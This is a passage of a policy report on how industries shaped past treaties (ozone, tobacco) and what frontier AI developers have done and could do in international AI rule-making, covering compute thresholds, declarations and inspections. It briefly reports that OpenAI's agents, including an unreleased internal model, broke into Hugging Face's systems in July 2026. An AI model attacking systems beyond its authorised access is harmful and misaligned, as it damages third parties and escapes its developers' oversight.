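| Cybercrime | How providers handle police demands | No, but costs and legal risks | Police and prosecutors | Papers from accredited observers | Narrower rule on data held abroad; most demands refused | Three ratifications by early November 2026 |

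### Five explanations

Firms may help when they expect to be better off with a treaty than without it. This explanation fits more of the cases than the narrower one that firms help when a ban spares their profits. The narrower one fits chemical companies, which no longer sold weapons and supported the ban, and coal and oil companies, which fought limits on their main product. It does not fit the biological weapons talks, where drug companies, which sold no weapons either, resisted visits that could expose their secrets. The broader explanation is hard to test, because outsiders usually infer what a firm expected from what it did.

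Conflict between industries seems to protect negotiators, since each side points out what the other leaves out. The 1996 copyright talks are the best example. But negotiators dealing with the chemical associations, which all wanted the same protections, did well without a rival industry because governments could send their own teams into plants. Conflict can also end suddenly, as it did when the telephone companies settled with copyright owners in 1998.

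Observed trials give negotiators better evidence than a company's assertions do, and the strongest support for this comes from the chemical weapons talks. Practice visits in Canada, Brazil and Australia also gave reassuring results, but the biological weapons protocol still failed. No such trial took place at an American drug plant, so the results did little to address the doubts of the United States, the most skeptical government.

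A fourth explanation is that firms that enter early help design the treaty, while firms that enter late resist it. Chemical manufacturers backed a ban 15 years before it opened for signature, whereas the drug companies set out their terms after talks had begun. Mining companies do not fit this pattern, because they had a bill before Congress two years before the seabed conference opened and used the time to organize against its rules. The telephone companies won their main point at the very end of the copyright talks. Early entry probably matters most when firms help work out inspection procedures, which takes years, and least when they want a clause deleted.

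The last explanation, that governments decide rather than firms, is always formally true, but firms can change what governments will accept, especially if officials know little about the technology. The US and European governments supported the 1996 article on temporary copies, for example, and delegates dropped it after the carriers objected. Still, companies can get too much credit, because governments can have their own reasons for a position, as the Pentagon did for opposing biological inspections.

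A single case can show that an explanation fails as a general rule, but seven cases are too few to prove any of these explanations correct. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and seven cases cover at most seven of them. The cases were also chosen because firms visibly took part, which leaves out talks that companies ignored or influenced in secret. They are not independent either, since American firms and the US government matter in all seven.

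The ozone and tobacco treaties provide a further test because they treated industry in opposite ways. Company engineers served on the ozone treaty's advisory panels, while the tobacco treaty requires governments to keep the industry away from policy.

### The ozone treaty: industry engineers as advisers

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronic circuits. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The 1987 Montreal Protocol at first required only a 50 percent cut in CFCs over about ten years. Governments later strengthened it to end most CFC use in industrial countries by 1996.

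DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, spent a decade arguing that regulators should wait for better science. But in September 1986 it supported an international limit on CFCs, and in March 1988 it announced that it would stop making them, days after a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. DuPont has since described the decision to stop as voluntary and based on that science.

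Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, add a commercial explanation. A US ban on CFC spray cans in the 1970s had left American producers with too much capacity, and prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, but customers would not buy them while CFCs remained available. A treaty would create a market for the substitutes and also bind European producers, who had gained market share when only the United States restricted spray cans.

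DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, so *Du Pont*, a hostile case study, goes too far in claiming that the chemical industry had always planned to control the market for replacements. In 1986 DuPont's scientists concluded that growing CFC production would damage the ozone layer. Science and profit then favored the same course, and the record doesn't show how much each influenced the company.

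*The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) reports that DuPont committed more than $30 million to CFC substitutes in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989. A company that expected CFCs to survive would have had little reason to spend that money, so negotiators did not need to know DuPont's motive. In terms of the cheap talk model, the spending was more believable than a statement because it was costly.

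Governments still needed to know how quickly users of CFCs could manage without them. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) set up a technology panel that first reported in 1989, and governments invited industry experts to join. Gareau (2010), in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, writes that industry staff made up most of the expert panels on CFCs. The organizers kept CFC producers out in 1989 because they expected the producers to be obstructive. When they later admitted producers, they met no obstruction.

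The panel supplies technical and economic information but "does not recommend policy," according to its terms of reference, published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat. *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (2015) stresses that the treaty's advisers sent their findings directly to member states, without political editing.

The treaty's deadlines tightened as the panel found that faster cuts were possible. In 1989 the panel found that countries could cut the five main CFCs by more than 95 percent by 2000, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase them out by 2000. In 1991 it found that nearly all use could stop between 1995 and 1997, and in 1992 governments moved the deadline to 1996. Falkner points out that the main producers had accepted an eventual phase-out before the first report, so the panel partly confirmed what industry insiders knew.

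Companies that used CFCs contributed knowledge that the chemical makers lacked or had no reason to offer. Chemical firms warned that CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning circuit boards, would be especially hard to replace. In 1988 the telephone company AT&T and a partner showed that a naturally derived product could clean the boards, and other electronics firms redesigned their processes so that the boards needed no cleaning. World use of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. The panel's finding that users could eliminate 90 to 95 percent of ozone-depleting solvents by 2000 also weakened the case of manufacturers of methyl chloroform, another solvent. Governments added it to the treaty in 1990 despite the manufacturers' lobbying.

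The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* reports that countries had phased out 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances by 2010. *Methodological and Technological issues in Technology Transfer*, by the UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, describes the phase-out as faster and cheaper than the negotiators had expected.

### Where the ozone panels worked less well

The panels did less well when industry had no replacement it wanted to sell, or had just invested in one. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) harmed the ozone layer less than the CFCs they replaced, and DuPont hoped to meet up to 40 percent of former CFC demand with them. In 1995 the panel advised that ending HCFC use by 2015 was technically possible but too expensive, because cooling equipment would last longer than that. Governments settled on 2020, with ten more years for servicing old equipment. The panel's reason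 was legitimate, but the result also benefited the companies that made HCFCs and the equipment, and environmental groups criticized it.

Methyl bromide, a pesticide that growers use to treat soil for strawberries and tomatoes, caused more trouble. The 65-member committee on methyl bromide included producers with no plans to sell an alternative. In 1995 most members thought a 50 percent cut was feasible by 2001, while a minority was split between those who thought a complete phase-out was feasible and those who thought only a cut of a few percent was. Leaders of the process told the policy scholar Edward Parson, whom Gareau quotes, that they faced the obstruction over methyl bromide that they had once expected from CFC makers.

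The comparison is unusually informative because both chemicals came under the same treaty and the same system of panels. The producers probably acted differently in part because they differed in what they could sell next. US farmers' strong support for methyl bromide was another reason.

Obstruction on the committee also explains only part of the delay. By 1998 the committee had found alternatives for 95 percent of uses, and in 2003 it reported alternatives for all strawberry and tomato growing. Governments still allowed the United States almost 10,000 tonnes of methyl bromide for 2005. The exemption clause made this easier, because a country could keep methyl bromide if losing it would cause a "significant market disruption", whereas it could keep CFCs only where they were critical for health, safety or the functioning of society. The US government decided whether its own growers met the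 market disruption test, and by 2009 the United States held more than 90 percent of the world's exemptions.

In 2012, the treaty's members adopted new terms of reference for the panel, with a code of conduct and rules on conflicts of interest (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XXIV/8*). Panel members now declare their interests every year. In July 2026, governments discussed the panel's report on funding for phase-outs in developing countries, according to UNEP.

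Specialists disagree about whether other treaties should copy this system. *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, in Issues in Science and Technology, urges climate policymakers to enlist industry experts in the same way. *Just Say No to Greenhouse Gas Emissions Targets*, in the same magazine, argues that the ozone treaty is no model for problems that lack its main features. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, some of those features were that fewer than half a dozen major producers stood to gain from the new market and that the cost was spread thinly over many users. Most of the cost of cutting greenhouse gases would fall on a few industries.

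### The tobacco treaty: keeping the industry away

The World Health Organization sponsored the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which took effect in 2005. Its Article 5.3 requires members to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". In November 2008 the members adopted the *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*, which apply to all branches of government. The guidelines contain eight recommendations and 34 more detailed ones, according to *Firm foundation or neglected cornerstone?* (Ralston, Bialous and Collin, 2022).

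The guidelines advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when regulation makes it necessary, to do so openly, and to refuse partnerships and gifts. Governments can still learn from the companies, because the guidelines recommend compulsory reports on production, sales and lobbying. The introduction cites a WHO resolution stating that the industry had acted for years with the "express intention of subverting the role of governments". The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *How to Protect Public Policy from the Tobacco Industry* describes the conflict of interests as "fundamental and irreconcilable".

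Excluding industry from the tobacco talks had fewer drawbacks than it would have had in the ozone talks, for two reasons. First, public health researchers could study smoking, taxes and advertising without the companies' help, so governments lost little by keeping the companies at a distance. Second, cigarette makers lose sales if the treaty works, whereas DuPont expected to sell replacements for the restricted chemicals. This difference is now less clear because large tobacco companies also sell vapes and heated tobacco, which they present as less harmful substitutes. Under the guidelines, regulators can demand the data behind such claims without making the companies partners.

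There is little evidence on results. *SEATCA Tobacco Industry Interference Index* (Assunta and Dorotheo, 2015) scored seven Southeast Asian countries from questionnaires that local correspondents filled in. Brunei had the least industry interference and Indonesia the most. The industry had more influence on policy in countries that had more unnecessary contact with it. This is consistent with the reasoning behind the guidelines, but a government that already favors the industry will meet it more often, and Indonesia had not joined the treaty.

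Many governments have not fully carried out the article. *Implementing the World Health Organization* (Bhojani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a study of 17 of the 19 Indian states that had adopted such policies by 2023, started from the premise that implementation remained "far from desired". *Impact of implementation of the WHO FCTC on the tobacco industry's behaviour* (Bialous, 2019) concluded that neither the treaty nor the guidelines had completely stopped the industry from interfering. These assessments suggest that the rule is hard to enforce, but they do not show that it fails where governments follow it.

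The guidelines also came after states had written the treaty, so they are better evidence on how to protect later decisions than on how to draft a first text.

### Safeguards the record supports

Each of these safeguards rests on one or two cases, and some on a failure that it might have prevented.

- Experts from industry should report what is technically possible, and governments should make the decision. The ozone panel worked this way, and because it reported separately, anyone could see when governments departed from its findings on methyl bromide.
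- A technical panel needs members who use the technology or sell alternatives, as well as its makers. Electronics firms showed that CFC-113 was replaceable, while producers with nothing else to sell obstructed the methyl bromide committee.
- Negotiators should agree on a strict test for exemptions before anyone applies for one. The "market disruption" test let the United States keep using methyl bromide after the committee had found alternatives.
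- Trials should take place at the sites of the firms and countries that object most, with officials from a second country present. Joint trials helped the chemical weapons negotiators, and the missing American trials left the drug companies' warnings about biological inspections untested.
- If companies keep their costs private, delegations can use an independent model that both sides are able to question. The MIT model did this in the seabed talks.
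- Everyone on a national delegation should disclose their employer and funder. At the climate conferences, a new disclosure rule revealed many more fossil fuel lobbyists, but campaigners still cannot see who funds people with government badges. Nobody has shown that disclosure changed the wording of a climate decision.
- Governments should publish proposals while they can still change them. In 2012 many telecommunications proposals reached the public only through leaks, which made it harder to check Google's claims about them.
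- People without a commercial ally need their own access to the talks. Libraries depended on the telephone and computer companies in the copyright dispute and lost influence when those companies settled.
- Officials who would use a new power should check what firms say about it. Police could test Microsoft's claim that live collection of traffic data was not feasible. They also want more power, so their answers need checking too.
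- Governments should limit contact and require written data instead if an industry loses whenever the treaty succeeds and others hold the necessary facts. Both conditions held for tobacco when governments wrote the guidelines. In the chemical weapons talks neither did, and a similar rule would have cost the negotiators much of what they learned about commercial plants.

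## What frontier AI developers have done so far in international rule-making

Governments have not yet begun negotiating a treaty on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies train these models. Industry observers have, however, followed the drafting of a treaty on AI in general, and model providers have commented on a European rulebook. In 2026, company heads repeatedly advised governments and signed voluntary pledges.

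### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. The drafting committee included its 46 member states, the European Union and 11 other countries, among them the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. Sixty-eight representatives of industry, universities and civil society took part as observers. Early in 2023, at the request of the United States, the committee moved the drafting into a group open only to states, though observers could still comment at the full sessions.

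The main dispute was over whether the treaty should cover private firms. The United States wanted it to cover public authorities and to let each state decide whether to extend it to companies. The European Commission and rights groups wanted companies covered from the start. Article 3 is a compromise. A government that uses a chatbot to assess benefit claims must follow the treaty's principles, even if a contractor runs the system. If a company sells the same chatbot to the public, the state must address the risks, but it can either apply the treaty's obligations to the company or take "other appropriate measures".

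The treaty also largely exempts systems still in research and development, so most of a developer's work before release falls outside it. These limits suited technology companies, but the outcome alone does not show that the companies caused it. The US government had its own reason to want the limits, since Congress had passed no general law on companies' use of AI.

### The EU's Code of Practice

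The EU's AI Act places legal duties on providers of general-purpose models. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. Thirteen independent experts, many of them academics, drafted the code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Nearly 1,000 participants could comment on the drafts, and model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, complained that this gave the providers better access than other participants had.

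Some of the changes favored the companies. The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. The third, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks that providers only had to consider, and members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the act protested. The final code names four risks that every provider of the most advanced models must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also look for other risks themselves. The companies plausibly influenced these changes, since they had complained that the drafts went beyond the act. The act's definition of systemic risk, which centers on what the most advanced models can do, also gave the chairs a reason to shorten the list.

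Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the act and show their compliance in another way.

### Advice at the G7 and the United Nations

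On 17 June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined G7 leaders at a closed lunch in Évian, France. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked for a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies, according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an international forum to set globally accepted testing standards. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted countries to cooperate on access to frontier models and on chip trade, and to exclude China, according to one unnamed CNBC source cited in PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition* (2026). *Leading AI Execs* describes excluding China as the executives' shared proposal, but the excerpt OpenAI released of Altman's remarks refers to "cooperation among nations".

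The executives gave advice at the lunch, which produced no agreed text. Brookings called the offer self-serving because one set of rules would spare companies the cost of obeying many. It still thought governments should accept the offer if civil society joined the process and the standards were enforceable. Brookings disclosed that Google and Meta are among its donors. Allied governments also had a reason to hesitate over US leadership, because days before the lunch the Trump administration had forced Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its newest models.

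In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to every country, and a scientific panel of 40 experts. Governments and other participants, including companies, discuss non-military AI at the Dialogue, and the co-chairs summarize the discussion. The first full session was due in Geneva in July 2026. The Dialogue does not negotiate treaty text, so companies have no draft clauses there to try to change.

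On 23 September, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. China has a permanent seat on the Council, so Amodei was addressing a government that he had reportedly wanted to exclude in June. The two positions are compatible, since in June he was talking about access to models and chips and in September about dangers that every country shares.

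A day before the briefing, a group of governments launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) counted 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union as its first signatories. They wanted companies to publish safety protocols, with mandatory testing and outside review. Governments would agree on common standards and report serious incidents to each other. The UN would consider a new body that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when a model crossed a capability threshold, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency oversees nuclear material. Only political leaders signed, and none were from the United States or China. By late October, PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) counted more than 30 leaders behind a call for an international AI agency, apparently the same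 one.

### A standards body without a government above it

OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the three companies had been in contact for several weeks and did not need an exemption from antitrust law to coordinate on safety (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026).

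The details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information for *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). They said the companies hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. It would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents and certify independent auditors. It would also turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices.

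Hassabis had publicly proposed such a body on 14 July. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which must approve most of its rules. The AI companies had also wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order on it stalled. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of the report, attributes the delay to public objections from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

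Without independent oversight of the standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create, nobody outside the industry could reject a weak standard. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) found no account of how the authority would enforce its rules. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, would probably be outside the first round of evaluations. Some people in the industry also worry that the standards could keep competitors out. The authority would not be international, but treaty negotiators might later take their definitions of "frontier model" or "serious incident" from existing standards. Firms at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) influence treaties in a similar way, through technical work done before negotiations.

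### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September, President Donald Trump and representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a 308-word voluntary agreement at the White House. AP reports that it calls for safety protocols and internal teams to monitor the companies' work. Sanger (2026) found it close to the pledges President Joe Biden obtained from many of the same firms in 2023, except that the companies also promised to embed outside experts who could raise the alarm during development. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, told AP that the new text lacked the 2023 version's specific guidelines on tests and transparency reports. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, said the accord was "no substitute for hard law".

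David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, preferred the accord to "waiting years for some international agreement that would probably never happen." A voluntary pledge can therefore also be used to argue against negotiating a treaty. Sacks had a point about how long international agreements take, since the Biden administration needed about 18 months to get China to agree to one sentence on keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons.

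Six governments and ten companies signed a declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere among the companies, and Canada, Norway and Bahrain among the governments. Britain, Japan and the United States, whose Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, attended but did not sign.

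According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and have a way to shut the models down. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on liability for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. Both groups agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a common public repository.

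The French presidency presented the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) as the first declaration to gather company commitments to a coordinated international response, but its signatories cite the Seoul commitments, in which 16 companies made safety pledges in 2024. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacked teeth. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Paris Call and the White House Accord, while Google and Meta signed only the Accord.

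### The US–China dialogue

Trump and President Xi Jinping of China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named with Trump's preferred term for AI, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides expected to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

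Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, a Romanian article citing Reuters, reports that Trump told NBC they both wanted at least minimal safeguards but "did not get into definitions".

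Officials have described no role for companies in the dialogue. Huang attended the Trump–Xi summits in May and September, but that is not the same as joining the talks on AI safety, and Nvidia sells chips that the two governments are fighting over. The dialogue will still depend on developers, who usually learn of a dangerous incident before any government does and run most of the tests that officials want to compare. The Tribune points out that the two governments have not said which incidents would justify using the channel. A company's decision about what to tell Washington could therefore affect what Beijing hears about.

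### Companies for and against pacing

Companies disagree about pacing, meaning a deliberate limit on how fast frontier models advance. On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging developers to hold back the most advanced systems while researchers studied the dangers. Altman and Musk quickly endorsed it. Zuckerberg told NBC he did not think the industry needed to slow down, and Huang questioned new regulation. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, told the Security Council that control of AI by a few companies and countries was a bigger danger than powerful AI itself. He said that when OpenAI's agents broke into his company's systems in July, the safeguards in closed American models blocked his staff from using them for defense, so they turned to an open Chinese model.

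These positions fit the companies' business interests. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models and could afford extensive testing. Hugging Face depends on open models, and slower development could reduce Nvidia's chip sales. But business interests do not predict every position, since Google also sells closed models and did not join the Paris Call.

The companies that favor pacing say that competition puts cautious developers at a disadvantage. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, and says it lost ground to rivals as a result. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, starting with the ability to reliably monitor a model's behavior,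 according to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026).

OpenAI suggested comparing models partly by perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* notes that OpenAI published its own progress on the measure, although competitors could learn from it. Perplexity depends heavily on the test text, so a fair comparison would require someone other than the companies to choose the text and keep it out of their training data.

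Critics gave AP another explanation, that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to please investors before going public and to prepare for elections in which voters might turn against the industry. OpenAI's pause is better evidence of sincerity than an essay because it was costly, like DuPont's spending on CFC substitutes. But the pause followed break-ins by OpenAI's own agents, so the company may have needed it to protect itself.

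### Who wrote the rules

| Event | What companies did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Observed, outside the closed drafting group | Binding on states that ratify |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Commented on drafts, then most large developers signed | Voluntary way to meet a binding law |
| G7 lunch, June 2026 | Advised | No agreed text |
| UN Global Dialogue | May attend and speak | Discussion and summary |
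| Call for Control, September 2026 | Did not sign; governments launched it | Non-binding |
| Security Council briefing, September 2026 | Advised | Requests to governments |
| Standards body | Designing it themselves | Planned for early 2027 |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six signed | Voluntary |
| US–China dialogue | No announced role | Incident channel agreed, terms undefined |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Ten signed | Voluntary |

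The clearest case of a frontier developer drafting legal text is in domestic law. Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The bill would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans and accept regular review by outside evaluators. The government could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that a disaster was foreseeable and imminent. The disaster would have to cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping control.

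The bill would help Anthropic in some ways but not others. It would cover only developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion, so it would not keep small rivals out in the way Stigler's theory might predict. But it would override some state laws and bar every federal agency except the Commerce Department from suspending a model. A cyberattack expected to cost $200 million would not meet the bill's damage test.

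### Two studies of influence

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about regulatory capture. The experts worried mainly that companies would prevent regulation, weaken it, or skew it toward some goals over others. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten the industry's influence over academic research, and nine its management of information. The study helps identify channels that are not visible in drafts, such as a private lunch with heads of government. But the counts measure how many experts named a channel, not how often companies used it or whether it worked, and the interviews predate the events of 2026.

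Birhane and colleagues (2026) used 100 news articles to identify 27 mechanisms by which the industry influences regulation. Articles record actual events, so this evidence depends less on experts' general impressions than on what journalists could find out and chose to cover. Successful private lobbying is the hardest kind to report, and conflict attracts more coverage than routine technical help. A list of mechanisms also cannot establish capture in a particular case, which requires comparing successive drafts. Researchers could do this for the EU code, which went through several published drafts, but not yet for the White House Accord, because only its finished text was made public.

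## Roles AI developers could play in drafting an agreement

Governments have not begun to negotiate a frontier AI treaty, so developers could still influence every part of one. Its drafters would have to define the systems it covers, set a threshold, and write rules on declarations, inspections, secrets and incident reports. Developers know things about all six subjects that officials do not, but cloud companies, chip makers or government testers have much of the same information on some of them.

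### Which systems the agreement covers

Only a developer knows every model it is training. Outsiders usually learn of a model when the company releases it, and some models are never released. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased internal research model carried out most of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. A treaty that covered only released models would not have applied to it.

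A developer that wanted a narrow treaty could propose that it cover only released models, which would sound reasonable because those are the only models the public uses. Cloud companies could help officials judge the proposal, since they can see that a customer has run tens of thousands of chips for weeks, even if they cannot see what the customer is training. Government testers, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), could ask for confidential lists of unreleased models.

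### A threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations

Most proposals select models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train them. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposed treaty thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25, and President Biden's 2023 executive order used 10^26. Compute works only as a first filter, because a model that took more operations to train is usually more capable but not necessarily dangerous. Officials like using compute because chips are physical objects they can count.

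Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, lists 33 publicly known models that it estimates were trained with at least 10^25 floating-point operations. The newest models on the list are from about mid-2025, so the totals are higher now, but the list shows which companies each threshold would cover.

| | Threshold of 10^25 | Threshold of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 33 | 2, or 10 if every model without an estimate exceeds it |
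| Developers | 12 | 2 (Anthropic and xAI), or 4 with Google and OpenAI |
| Developers outside the United States | 5 | None |

The higher threshold would exempt at least eight developers: ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu in China, Mistral in France, Aramco in Saudi Arabia, and Inflection, Meta and Nvidia in the United States. Only American companies would have duties, which might please the Chinese government and make it hard to persuade the US Senate to approve the treaty. Inspectors would also have far fewer companies to visit.

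The lower threshold has some appeal for the largest developers because it puts smaller rivals under the same duties. Suppose compliance costs each covered developer $10 million a year. That is 0.05 percent of revenue for a company earning $20 billion and 10 percent for one earning $100 million. Stigler would have expected the larger company to see this advantage. But OpenAI has eight models on the list, Google six and Anthropic five, so if each model needed its own tests, the lower threshold would also raise their costs.

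Only developers know exactly how many operations it took to train a model. Epoch AI had no figure for eight of the 33 models, all eight from OpenAI or Google. Its estimates of compute from test scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average when it checked the method. It estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 operations, but an error of that size could put the true figure at 1.4 × 10^26, above the higher threshold.

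A developer could hide a biased answer more easily in the rule for counting compute than in the threshold. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* counts only the final training run, not the experiments before it. Under that rule, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 would probably both fall below a threshold of 10^26 operations. The largest listed models from Aramco, Huawei and Inflection are so close to 10^25 that a rule ignoring a fifth of the compute would exempt all three from a threshold set there. A company could also ask negotiators to discount low-precision operations, which use shorter numbers and run faster on chips.

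Either threshold would soon need revision. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. This growth is a reason to raise the threshold so that inspectors can keep up, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let a developer build an equally capable model with less compute. Developers see the algorithmic gains first and would have an interest in mentioning only the growing number of models. One draft treaty that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would require its members to meet at least once a year to reconsider the threshold, so companies' advice would matter long after the treaty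 was signed.

### Declarations of chips and training runs

Developers know which chips they used for each training run, but their declarations would leave out most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

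Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. These companies could separately declare how many chips each customer rented and for how long. They aren't neutral, since Google and Meta train frontier models themselves and Amazon runs a very large data center for Anthropic. Chip makers' sales records would be another check, and a false declaration would have to match all of these records.

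The timing of declarations matters because large clusters work fast. *My picture of the present in AI*, a LessWrong forum discussion, includes an unofficial estimate that 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips perform about 4 × 10^20 low-precision operations a second and that training uses about 40 percent of that capacity. Such a cluster would pass 10^25 operations in about 17 hours and 10^26 in about a week. Inspectors would learn little about it from annual declarations, which suit chemical plants, unless the declarations listed each run. A developer that wanted weak rules could therefore propose yearly averages, or one total for the whole company instead of a figure for each site.

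*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), an unofficial draft treaty, would move AI chips into declared facilities. The drafters expect few problems with large data centers, because intelligence agencies probably know where they are. An international body would coordinate national governments' oversight of smaller ones.

### Inspections of data centers and models

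An AI developer's engineers know what normal operation looks like and where someone could hide a training run. The companies that build and supply data centers know the buildings and equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists checks that would not depend on the developer's word, including security cameras, satellite images and suppliers' documents. Inspectors could also compare a building with its plans to look for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites.

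Inspecting a model is harder. Outside evaluators and government institutes can test whether a model helps with tasks such as cyberattacks, but the UK AI Security Institute has warned that these tests cannot certify a system as safe. A model that scores poorly on a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but a high score does not show that it could help a novice build a weapon. Developers know which prompts and settings bring out a model's full ability, so evaluators working without their help could underestimate what the model can do.

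A developer could weaken these rules by arguing that inspections should wait for better technology, such as devices that verify what a chip computed without revealing the data. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, accept that many ideal tools do not exist yet, but argue that physical access to data centers can often take their place. A clause letting the developer decide which equipment was relevant would weaken the rules just as much.

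### How a trial inspection could run

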